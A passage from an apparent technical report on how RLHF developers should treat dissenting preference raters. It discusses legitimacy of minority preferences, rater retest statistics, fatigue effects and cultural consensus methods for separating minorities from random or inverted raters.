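The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. The dissenters hold the preference that they expressed, and would express it again.
2. They answered the question that the developer meant to ask.
3. A preference that people really hold deserves weight in what the model does.

The developer can test whether a preference persists by asking the same raters again, but a stable answer does not show that they answered the intended question. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. A rater who always reads it as "informative" will be consistent but will still not be measuring what the developer wanted. The developer should rewrite the question rather than remove that rater or build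 a special version of the model for people like them.

The weakest premise is that a preference deserves weight just because it is sincere. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, requires preferences to be consistent but does not specify which ones are acceptable. A cruel person's preferences can be consistent. Because people build their preferences out of reasons and values, they propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. On this view, a rater's vote is evidence about the standard. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats preferences as evidence for alignment but not its final test.

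Kazeev and Phan doubt that negotiation is enough, since people with destructive values could negotiate an agreement that endorses them. They want a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room for pluralism above it. The difficulty is deciding who sets that minimum. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes the risk that an AI system's built-in norms give some people illegitimate authority over others when no agreed moral theory can justify the choice of norms. Kazeev and Phan reply that outside standards can settle much of the minimum. This works well for accuracy but less well for lawfulness because, as they concede, some governments require models to affirm particular claims.

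A weaker version of the premise survives these objections. Anyone who sets aside a sincere preference must give a reason other than its rarity. This gives a workable definition of a *legitimate* minority preference. The factual conditions are that the raters mean what they say, stand by it, and have answered the question they were asked. The other conditions require judgment about the content of the preference. It must concern a matter on which reasonable people differ and which facts alone cannot settle, a condition that *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) places on pluralism. Acting on the preference must also not wrong other people.

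### Four hard cases

A preference for short answers is the easy case. If twenty raters prefer three sentences and eighty prefer a page, the majority isn't tracking a right answer, because there is none, so the argument for trimming fails. The argument for keeping the twenty works, but little depends on it. Coyne lets designers decide matters of style, since the product and its reputation are theirs, so they can choose long answers without consulting anyone. They should then say that this is their choice, because the twenty made no mistake. If they collected the votes to learn what customers like, they need all of them.

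Now suppose that twenty raters, all from one community, prefer an answer that recommends antibiotics for a cold. Their belief is sincere and stable, but it should carry no weight in what the model says about colds, because antibiotics do not act on viruses. Trimming gives the right result here only because these raters happen to be the minority. If the developer had recruited mainly from that community, they would be the majority, and trimming would remove the raters who knew better. It is safer to check the claim with pharmacists or against the medical literature. The votes are still worth keeping as a record of what people believe, so that the model can be trained to address common misconceptions.

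A religious norm about offence is harder, because a single vote can express two claims. Suppose twenty out of a hundred raters reject a joke that uses a sacred name. Their votes are the best available evidence that people of their faith find the joke offensive, and averaging them with the votes of eighty people who don't share the faith makes that evidence worse. Whether the model should refuse to tell the joke to anybody is a separate question, on which the twenty have a say but no veto. Coyne's sample instructions have raters judge separately whether most people would find an output offensive and whether the system should be unable to produce it.

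Finally, twenty raters prefer answers that insult an ethnic minority. They pass every factual test, understood the question, answered sincerely, agree with one another, and would vote the same way next month. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list anti-social preferences like these among the known problems of aligning AI with what people want. The developer should refuse to train on these preferences, but the reason cannot be that few raters hold them. If eighty raters preferred the insults, a robust estimator would discard the twenty who objected. The reason for excluding such preferences must be a rule about harm to others that applies however many raters hold them.

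Swapping the shares is a useful test for any proposed removal, because turning the twenty into eighty changes a statistic computed from the votes but not the right treatment of the medical claim and the insults. Statistics can show that a preference is sincere, stable and shared, but whether it is legitimate is a moral and political judgment that somebody has to make and answer for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI systems in general cannot align equally with everyone, so some preferences will be served less well than others whatever the developer does. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to report what they have ruled out, who made that decision, and whether the rule suppresses some populations more than others. The last item matters for the insults too, since a careless rule against abuse could also remove the religious raters' complaints about it.

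### What raters disagree about

In practice, most disagreement resembles the taste for short answers more than the other cases. The best evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which examined two datasets with several raters per comparison. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of outputs with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters, who scored each output from 1 to 5. The public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues restored them.

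In a diverging pair, raters disagree on which output is better and at least one has more than a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. We can't tell from these rates whether raters had different preferences or made mistakes. If all MultiPref raters had the same preferences but each independently picked the wrong output 12% of the time, the four raters would still disagree on about 40% of pairs.

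To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent sources of disagreement into ten categories. Three of the researchers then independently labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset and reached moderate agreement.

| Apparent source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
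| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One output complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the outputs | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can fall into several categories. Style is the most common source of disagreement. No category covers moral or political views as such, although the disputes over refusals come close. The finding that most disagreement is not noise therefore doesn't show that most of it is about values.

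Zhang and colleagues write that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of disagreements. Xu, Santosh and Plank cite the study for a stronger claim, that fewer than 25% of the cases are pure annotation error. The data do not support this as an estimate of how often raters make mistakes. The "errors" row counts flaws in the models' outputs, such as invented facts, which raters may miss or weigh differently, and no row counts raters' own mistakes. The researchers inferred causes by reading the outputs, without asking the raters to explain or repeat their choices. If a rater clicked at random on a pair in which one answer was much longer, the researchers would probably attribute the disagreement to length. The true share of rater mistakes could be well above or below a quarter. In an appendix, Xu, Santosh and Plank say that separating error from real variation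 remains difficult.

A reward model's confidence, measured by the gap between its scores for two outputs, doesn't help identify the pairs that raters disagree about. Zhang and colleagues tested whether Bradley–Terry models give these contested pairs smaller gaps than other pairs. On MultiPref, the gaps ranked a contested pair correctly against another pair only 44% to 46% of the time, while guessing would get 50%. A model that predicted both an average score and a spread of scores for each output reached 62%, and it was just as accurate at predicting which output raters preferred. Methods that flag a vote because it contradicts a large score gap are therefore likely to flag sincere votes on contested pairs.

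AI judges also pick a winner about as often when raters disagree as when they agree. In MultiPref, one judge did so on 74% of the diverging pairs and 73% of the pairs where raters agreed. When raters were split between an output that complied with a request and one that refused, it chose the compliant output 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. This is one more reason to distrust a higher win rate after trimming.

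### Splitting the task

Since one vote can mix several kinds of judgment, Coyne recommends dividing the task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. The following procedure builds on that advice:

1. Break "which is better?" into questions about one quality each. Keep whether a claim is true apart from whether the model should discuss it.
2. For each question, ask what would settle a dispute between the raters and the designers. If a fact would, use raters as evidence about that fact. If the views of some community would, poll that community.
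3. If neither would, ask who has to live with the result. Where it mainly concerns the look and feel of the product, let raters extend the designers' judgment. Where it affects many people who had no say, use a representative pool with authority, or have the company decide openly and take responsibility.
4. Word each question to fit its role, and write down the grounds for removing a vote before looking at any votes.

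Applied to the ageing parent, this might give four questions in place of one.

| Question for raters | Role | Grounds for removing a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Are the statements about costs and eligibility correct? | Evidence about a fact | It contradicts official rules or prices |
| Would you find this advice disrespectful? | Evidence about opinion | Carelessness or insincerity, never dissent |
| Does the answer follow our style guide? | Extension | It departs from the designers' own answers |
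| Should the model recommend one option or present both? | Authority | Carelessness or insincerity, never dissent |

The twenty raters who chose B may agree with the other eighty about the costs and the style, and differ only on the last question. Their disagreement then counts on that question, and the developer can still correct a wrong price.

For an existing dataset, the instructions and recruitment records are the best guide to what the raters' answers were for. If raters were only told to "choose the better answer", the target was undefined, and some of them probably guessed at company policy while others followed their own taste. In that case, disagreement alone doesn't justify removing a rater, and the developer needs other evidence of carelessness or manipulation.

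Asking raters separate questions costs more, and the answers must then be combined. Coyne concedes that someone must still decide how to weigh accuracy against respect or style, and suggests treating that weighting as one more question whose answers need a role. In a single overall vote, each rater applies their own weighting, which nobody can inspect.

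## Ask the same raters again

When the instructions don't settle whether a dissenting vote is an error, the cheapest way to get more evidence is to ask the same person again. Most developers never do this, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that raters in widely used feedback datasets rarely judge the same output twice.

### What single votes leave open

Saravanan and colleagues prove how much an anonymous vote count leaves undecided. In their model, each rater has some chance of preferring A, some chance of preferring B and some chance of having no preference, and these chances stay the same each time the rater sees the comparison. Call the first chance minus the second the rater's lean. It runs from 1, for someone who always prefers A, to −1, for someone who always prefers B. Three quantities then describe the comparison:

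- The average direction is the mean of the raters' leans.
- Persistent disagreement is the variance of the leans, meaning the average squared distance between a rater's lean and the mean.
- The share with no real preference is the average chance of having none.

A forced choice hides the last quantity, and the model assumes that a rater with no preference then tosses a fair coin.

The vote count determines only the average direction, which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the 80–20 vote. The same vote is compatible with any persistent disagreement from 0 to 0.64 and any share without a preference from 0 to 0.4, as long as the two add up to no more than 0.64. In world 1, where everybody picks A four times in five, every lean is 0.6 and the variance is 0. In world 2, eighty leans are 1 and twenty are −1, so the variance is 0.64, the maximum. A better statistical method can't help, because if two situations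 produce the same distribution of anonymous votes, any test for telling them apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

Raters with no preference may not choose like a fair coin. Suppose that 20 raters prefer A, 20 prefer B, and 60 have no preference and always click the output on the left. If A always appears on the left, the vote is 80 to 20 for A although opinion is evenly balanced. The developer needs to randomize the sides before using the vote to measure preference.

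### What a second answer adds

If a rater chooses A with probability p, two independent answers from that rater differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Answers from two randomly chosen raters differ with probability 2P(1 − P), where P is the average of p over all raters. In both worlds P is 0.8, so two different raters disagree 32% of the time.

The same rater's two answers separate the worlds. In world 1, p is 0.8 for everyone, so a rater who answers twice gives different answers 32% of the time. In world 2, p is either 1 or 0, and nobody ever changes their answer. The general rule is:

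persistent disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between different raters − disagreement of raters with themselves)

This gives 0 in world 1 and 2 × 0.32 = 0.64 in world 2. Saravanan and colleagues derive it from a covariance. They count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, multiply each rater's two answers, average the products, and subtract the square of the average vote. In world 1 the products average 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, and subtracting 0.6² leaves 0. In world 2 every product is 1, so subtracting 0.6² leaves 0.64.

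Real pools will usually fall between these extremes, and an intermediate result has several possible explanations. The table adds two such cases to the three worlds. In every row, the expected vote is 80 to 20, apart from rounding, and two different raters disagree 32% of the time.

| Who the raters are | Same rater disagrees with self | Persistent disagreement | Would click "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
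| World 1: everyone picks A four times in five | 32% | 0 | 0% |
| World 2: 80 always prefer A, 20 always prefer B | 0% | 0.64 | 0% |
| World 3: 80 prefer A, 20 campaign for B | 0% | 0.64 | 0% |
| 60 always prefer A, 40 have no preference | 20% | 0.24 | 40% |
| About 9 always prefer B, the rest pick A seven times in eight | 20% | 0.24 | 0% |

The last two rows call for different responses. In one, nobody prefers B, and the disagreement persists only because some raters prefer A and others have no preference. In the other, a small group consistently prefers B, and the remaining raters occasionally make mistakes. Asking the same raters again can't distinguish the two cases, but a "no preference" button can, because 40 raters would use it in the first case and none in the second.

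If 40% of answers are "no preference", the same 40% of raters may give that answer every time, or every rater may give it 40% of the time. Asking the same raters again with the "no preference" button available helps distinguish these cases. Saravanan and colleagues also recommend separating "these are equally good" from "I can't compare these", since a single button records only their total. "Equally good" suggests that the choice hardly matters, while "can't compare" suggests that the outputs trade off things the rater can't weigh against each other.

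They propose a rule for turning the estimates into a decision. If the share without a preference is high, the developer should ask a better question. If that share is low and persistent disagreement is high, the developer should preserve the separate preferences. If both are low, averaging is fine. They check for missing preferences first because answers given without a preference are random, and personalizing a model to random answers or averaging them would be a waste.

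The rule for persistent disagreement assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, apart from the rater's standing lean. Raters who remember their first answers violate this assumption. If raters in world 1 recognized half of the repeats and copied their earlier answers, they would contradict themselves only 16% of the time, and the formula would give a persistent disagreement of 0.32 when the true value is zero. A developer who repeats items too soon will therefore mistake noise for persistent disagreement.

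### How many repeats are enough

Saravanan and colleagues also work out how many votes guarantee the right decision under their rule. For every comparison, the developer needs at least

(32/Γ²) × ln(6Q/δ)

raters who answer twice. Here Q is the number of comparisons, δ is the acceptable chance of getting any of them wrong, and Γ is the smallest distance between a true value and the threshold for acting on it. The developer also needs four times as many single votes and a sixteenth as many votes with the "no preference" option.

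For one comparison, with a 5% chance of error and a distance of 0.15, the formula requires 6,809 raters who answer twice, 27,236 who answer once, and 426 who may abstain. That distance applies to worlds 1 and 2 if the thresholds are set at 0.15, as in the paper's simulations. For a hundred comparisons, the formula requires about 13,400 raters who answer twice on each one, which is more than any developer will collect.

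The numbers are so large because they hold in the worst case. The proof assumes only that each answer lies within fixed limits, so it allows for answers that vary as much as those limits allow. It then adds up the errors of several estimates as if they all occurred together. The number of raters also grows with the inverse square of the distance, so halving the distance quadruples the number of raters.

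Telling world 1 from world 2 takes far fewer raters, because raters repeat their answers at very different rates in the two worlds. If a dozen raters answer the 80–20 comparison twice and none changes their answer, world 1 is almost ruled out, since the chance of that happening there is 0.68^12, or about 1%. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, 512 single votes and at most 64 repeats and 64 votes with abstention per question were enough for reliable decisions when the true values were clearly on one side of the thresholds.

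A developer who can collect only a few repeats on each comparison can pool them across similar comparisons. Five repeats give almost no information about one comparison, but five on each of 200 similar comparisons make 1,000. If these come from many different raters, they are enough to measure a self-disagreement rate of 32% to within about three percentage points. The developer learns how much of the disagreement on this kind of question is persistent, but not which comparisons it comes from.

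The developer should calculate the gap within each comparison and then average the gaps. Combining the votes first can make raters who all agree look deeply divided. If everybody prefers the left output on one comparison and the right output on another, the combined votes for "left" split 50–50 even though every rater is perfectly consistent. It is also a mistake to pool questions that differ in kind. If half of them resemble world 1 and half resemble world 2, the average persistent disagreement is 0.32, which describes neither half.

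Small vote counts also bias the estimate of persistent disagreement. When five raters each vote once on a comparison that splits raters 80–20, squaring the average vote makes the estimate too low by 0.128 on average. Counting how often pairs of different raters disagree avoids this bias and is simpler to explain.

### Building repeats into a rating task

Ghafouri and colleagues give practical advice on collecting repeats. Combined with the results above, it leads to five steps:

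1. Store a pseudonymous rater identifier with every vote, along with the time and the side on which each output appeared. Without the identifier nobody can match a second answer to the first.
2. Repeat 5–8% of each rater's comparisons. Draw them at random within each type of content, put at least 20 other comparisons in between, and use a different session where possible.
3. Swap the left and right outputs in the repeat.
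4. For a separate set of comparisons, change the wording without changing the question. "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" make a fair pair. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" do not, because the second adds a criterion.
5. Let raters say that they have no preference or can't judge, and don't penalize them for it. If many people use the option on one question, the question probably needs work.

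Scoring exact repeats separately from reworded ones shows how much wording affects the answers. If raters match their own earlier answers 90% of the time on exact repeats but 70% on reworded ones, the wording is changing their answers, and removing raters would not fix that.

In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, 10,000 judgments at $0.50 each cost $5,000, and repeating 5% of them adds $250. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which at 5% takes 300 to 400 comparisons. Someone who does 50 comparisons will produce two or three repeats, which are useful in a pooled estimate but too few to judge that rater individually.

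### Judging a single rater

Suppose a rater answers ten comparisons twice, and the developer passes anyone who gives the same answer on at least eight. A rater who clicks at random has a 50% chance of matching on each repeat and passes 5.5% of the time. A rater who repeats their answer 90% of the time passes 93% of the time. With twenty repeats and a pass mark of sixteen, the random clicker's chance of passing drops to 0.6% and the consistent rater's rises to 96%.

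These figures depend a lot on which comparisons the developer repeats. A rater from world 1, who leans towards A by four to one, gives matching answers 68% of the time. If all ten repeats were that close, this rater would pass only 33% of the time despite reading every word, and raters who passed would be no more reliable than those who failed. Repeats of uncontested comparisons, where one output is plainly better, are therefore the right ones for judging a rater. Repeats of contested comparisons show whether the disagreement persists, and a rater who changes their answer on those has done nothing wrong.

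Swapping the order of the outputs on repeats catches raters who always click the same side. If the outputs stay in place, a rater who always clicks left matches their earlier choices on all ten repeats and looks perfectly reliable. That rater matches on none if the developer swaps the outputs every time. A random clicker would score zero only about once in a thousand tests, so that score is strong evidence of a habit. If the developer swaps only half of the repeats, the left-clicker matches on five out of ten, which is the typical score of a random clicker, and the two look the same unless the developer counts the swapped and unswapped repeats separately.

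Some raters who habitually choose the left output aren't careless. They read both outputs, find them equally good and choose the left one because the form requires an answer. If the habit disappears once a "no preference" button is available, the form was causing it.

### How often raters contradict themselves

Even attentive raters often change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. A world 1 rater would match at the same rate on an 80–20 comparison, but the format here was different because participants could also answer "about the same". Some of the mismatches may therefore come from people who moved from a slight preference to none.

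Participants' "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a developer who trained only on "much better" choices would lose every mild preference, including those that raters would repeat if asked again.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) tested attention and consistency separately. Its annotators rated how similar two responses were, and some pairs were identical, to check attention. They gave identical pairs the top score in 46 of 48 cases. But when they saw ordinary pairs again after a delay and in reversed order, they gave exactly the same rating in only 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Judging similarity is a different task from stating a preference, and 24 cases are few. Still, attentive annotators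 changed between a fifth and a third of their ratings, so a changed answer is weak evidence of inattention.

The largest analysis is by Ghafouri and colleagues, who searched two existing datasets for places where one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, people scored language models' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to find similar pairs, and counted a rater as inconsistent on a pair when the two scores differed by at least 15 points. Raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). The median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

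Those rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical replies as well as matching prompts, so in the others the rater may have liked one reply better. The rate also depends on which pairs are counted. In an appendix, it is 54.9% for a much larger pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs with the same similarity cut-off. In PluriHarms, no two prompts were identical, and four of the seven pairs differed in ways that ought to change the rating. For instance, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other in its pair asked about pupils' personal details.

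The three PluriHarms pairs that made the same request in different words are a fairer test. Each rater's two ratings differed by no more than 15 points in 70.8% of cases and by more than 30 points in 16.7%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the average rating was 79.6 for the first reactor prompt and 64.7 for the second. The wording may have swayed the raters, or they may have seen a difference that the researcher didn't.

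To find out what caused the contradictions, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart, and sorted them into four types.

| Response type | Meaning | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
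| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstood the task or did not read the reply | A reply that only repeated the user's question, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | The rater cares about the issue and has not made up their mind | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

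They suggest excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, asking a better question where preferences are constructed, fixing the task where there are artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

The types are useful, but the counts don't show how common each one is in RLHF data. The researchers selected only contradictory cases. Of the 44, 26 involved greetings, thanks or plain facts, and just four concerned moral or political questions. The sorting also relied partly on whether a stable preference about the content seemed plausible, which helps explain why all 18 cases about greetings and similar small talk were classed as non-attitudes and none of the value-laden ones were.

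### Why a consistency filter is not neutral

Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of PluriHarms suggests that filtering raters for consistency can be unfair to minorities, even though the filter ignores what raters prefer and checks only whether they repeat themselves. They gave each rater an inconsistency ratio and split the raters at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average, and across raters the ratio had a correlation of −0.65 with the average harm rating. When the researchers dropped the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

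The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the abstract describes them as the shift caused by filtering. Dropping one half moves the overall average by only about half as much, 6.6 points. The appendix counts flips differently. It draws five raters at a time, to imitate a small annotation budget, and compares their verdicts with those of the full pool. The verdict changed on 17 prompts when all five raters came from the consistent half, and on 11 when all five came from the other half. The paper does not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

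The inconsistency ratio divides the variation in a rater's scores on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores, so it isn't a retest either. A rater who gives every prompt on a theme the same score gets a low ratio, while one who scores the mild prompts 10 and the severe ones 90 gets a high ratio, even if that person would repeat each score exactly next week. The filter may therefore drop some of the people who draw the finest distinctions.

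A true retest can be biased too, because consistency depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose that eighty raters prefer A-type answers and choose them 95% of the time, while twenty prefer B-type answers more mildly and choose them 75% of the time. An A-type rater repeats their choice 90.5% of the time and passes the ten-repeat test with a probability of 94%. A B-type rater repeats theirs 62.5% of the time and passes with a probability of 21%. About 75 of the eighty A-types and 4 of the twenty B-types remain, so the minority shrinks from 20% of the pool to about 5%, even though the filter checks only whether raters repeat their choices, not which answers they prefer. Running the test on uncontested items, where both groups feel equally sure, largely removes this effect.

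Ghafouri and colleagues found that sex, age, education, income, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in raters' inconsistency, so the filter would probably not have removed one demographic group in bulk. But this result rests on 97 raters, and people can share a pattern of preferences without sharing a demographic trait. Even if a filter removes raters evenly by age and sex, it may still change the standard of harm in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering on consistency improves the final model.

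### Fatigue and strain

Consistency also varies with working conditions. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators labeled the sentiment of tweets over several batches. When all of a tweet's labels arrived within a minute of one another, agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.98 out of 1. When they arrived more than a day apart, it was 0.33 lower. Later batches were spread over longer periods, which the paper links to the university calendar, since annotators had coursework to finish.

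This is a correlation, and near-perfect agreement within a minute is high enough that annotators may have been working side by side. It still shows that agreement may fall late in a project because of the annotators' workload and not because the pool's views changed. If so, a developer who trims by disagreement would mostly remove work from the busiest weeks.

Fatigue that makes answers more random adds noise, but averaging over many votes still gives the right direction. A shared condition that pushes many raters the same way would be worse. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who work for long periods under stress, or with distressing material, may come to favor answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have no direct evidence from preference raters. Most of what researchers know about strain in this kind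 of work comes from content moderators.

Their arithmetic shows why the idea is worth testing. If 20% of votes come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance of preferring the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall share rises by 3 points. A 50–50 comparison becomes 53–47, and the fitted score gap moves from 0 to 0.12. With the weak training penalty of 0.1 used earlier in the report, that gap more than triples the odds of the comforting answer. Collecting more votes under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift, and it may add little precision because raters who share conditions give similar answers. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200 with a modest correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

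Repeats can reveal such a shift if the developer asks some comparisons early in one session and again late in another, and records the direction of each change. If 20 answers change, with about ten moving towards the comforting output and ten away from it, the changes look like ordinary noise. If 18 of the 20 move towards it, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, since it would produce a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about once in 2,500 tries. Randomizing when each comparison appears in a session allows a similar check across raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that the developer should first rule out other causes of drift, such as a change in the mix of prompts, the model or the instructions.

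A rater who always works in the same state will repeat the same answer, so retesting within one exhausting shift could make a distortion caused by fatigue look like a stable preference. This is another reason to spread repeats over different days.

### Consistent answers that mislead, and sincere ones that change

Campaigners pass every test in this section. The twenty in world 3 will vote for B again next week, even if the developer swaps the sides and rewords the question. Repeats can show that their votes are not mistakes, but they can't show that the votes are sincere. To check sincerity, the developer has to compare raters with one another and look for evidence outside the votes.

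Raters who understood the question differently, such as those who always take "helpful" to mean informative, also pass this test. Rewording the question helps only if the new wording happens to correct the misreading. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria, and comparing how different groups respond to particular questions. Interviews are simpler and can reveal an interpretation that nobody on the design team had considered.

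Conversely, sincere raters can change their answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. It treats changed answers as a problem for the usual practice of asking once, since a single survey could record an answer that the same person would not give a few days later. Someone who is torn over such a choice still cares about it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who chooses A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. That person would give the same answer on 62.5% of repeats and a random clicker on 50%, so ten repeats will often fail to tell them apart.

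People also change their minds for good. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers should respond differently to different causes of change, and finds that models trained on people with unstable moral preferences made more errors as time passed. A developer needs at least three answers from each rater to begin to tell a change of mind from noise. Among raters who switched from A to B between the first and second answers, those who have changed their minds will choose B again, while those answering at random will go back to A half of the time. If 30 out of 40 such raters stay with B, chance is an unlikely explanation, because that many would do so only about once in a thousand tries if they were all answering at random. The developer should then give the later answers priority and expect to ask again, since a model trained on the earlier ones reflects a view that these raters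 no longer hold.

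## Check whether the dissenters agree with one another

A rater who repeatedly gives an unusual answer may be the only person who holds that view. The developer can learn more by comparing the dissenters with one another. Raters who share a preference disagree with the majority on the same comparisons and in the same direction, while careless raters disagree with it on scattered comparisons.

### A minority rater and a random clicker

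The figures in this hypothetical example are original calculations. A hundred raters judge the same comparisons, with eighty in a majority group and twenty in a minority group. The groups agree on half of the comparisons and prefer opposite outputs on the other half. Every sincere rater votes with their own group 95% of the time and votes against it by mistake the other 5%.

A minority rater gives the majority's answer on 95% of the uncontested items and 5% of the contested ones, or 50% overall if half the items are contested. Someone who clicks at random also gives the majority's answer half of the time, so a filter that scores raters by their overall agreement with the majority can't distinguish the two. But two minority raters match each other whenever both follow their group or both depart from it, which happens 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time, compared with 50% for two random clickers.

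| Kind of rater | Gives the majority's answer on uncontested items | On contested items | On all items | Matches another rater of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 95% | 95% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Minority | 95% | 5% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Random clicker | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Inverter | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90.5% |

An inverter is someone who picks the opposite of the majority's answer, perhaps out of malice or because they have mixed up the buttons. Inverters agree with one another as much as minority raters do, and the two groups give the same answers on contested items. Only uncontested items, where minority raters side with the majority, can distinguish them. If a dataset contains only contested items, you can't tell whether a rater who always opposes the majority has different values or is an inverter.

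Splitting a rater's agreement by item type is therefore the most informative check, and it needs few items. If a developer requires at least eight correct answers on ten uncontested items, a minority rater passes 99% of the time and a random clicker 5.5%. However, it is hard to know which items are uncontested. With five votes per comparison, a unanimous vote is weak evidence that an item is uncontested, because about a quarter of the unanimous comparisons in this pool would be contested ones where no minority rater voted or those who did chose the majority answer by mistake. It is safer to write the uncontested items deliberately, for example by pairing a sensible answer with one that ignores the question.

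Agreement among dissenters is also useful evidence, but some careless raters agree with one another too. Two people who always click left will match 100% of the time unless the developer randomizes the sides separately for each rater. The campaigners in world 3 would also match one another, so agreement rules out independent guessing but not coordination.

When nobody knows in advance who the dissenters are, the developer can build an agreement matrix, a table with a row and a column for every rater. Each cell holds twice the match rate between two raters, minus 1, so that chance agreement scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. In the example, two raters from the same group score 0.81 and two from different groups score 0. A factor analysis then breaks the matrix into patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement the pattern accounts for. Each rater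 has a loading on each pattern, which measures how closely the rater follows it.

Here the majority's pattern has an eigenvalue of 65 and the minority's has an eigenvalue of 16.4. If the twenty dissenters had clicked at random and everyone had judged the same 100 comparisons, the second eigenvalue would be only about 2 by chance.

### One answer key or several

Anthropologists have a similar problem when they question people about a culture without knowing the right answers or who is well informed. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) proposed cultural consensus theory as a solution. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares the task to working out a test's answer key while grading the people who took it.

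In the theory, each person knows the answer to a question with probability D, their competence, and guesses otherwise. On a two-way question, two people with competences D₁ and D₂ match with probability D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂)/2. Doubling this and subtracting 1 leaves D₁D₂, so each cell of the agreement matrix, corrected this way, estimates the product of two competences. Separating the competences takes at least three people. If the corrected cells for three people are 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, their competences must be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The analyst then infers the answer key by giving more weight to the more competent people.

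Romney and colleagues tested this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. They estimated each student's competence without the answer key, and the estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The method also recovered the right answer to every question but one, where most students wrongly believed that someone called Burton starred in *Spartacus*. No method based on agreement could have corrected that error.

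These results assume that a single answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person's competence is the same on every question. As a check, Romney and colleagues require one dominant factor, several times larger than the next, on which nobody has a negative loading. Later researchers turned this into a rule of thumb that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second.

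The hypothetical pool passes the 3:1 test because its first eigenvalue, 65, is about four times its second, 16.4. The theory then assigns the majority a competence of 0.9 and the minority about 0, the same as random clickers, so the minority has no influence on the answer key. When half of the items are contested, the ratio of the eigenvalues is roughly the ratio of the group sizes, so the test misses any minority smaller than a quarter of the pool. The minority is harder to detect when fewer items are contested: at 20%, the ratio rises to 7.5 and the minority raters get a competence of about 0.63, so they look like people who know a little less.

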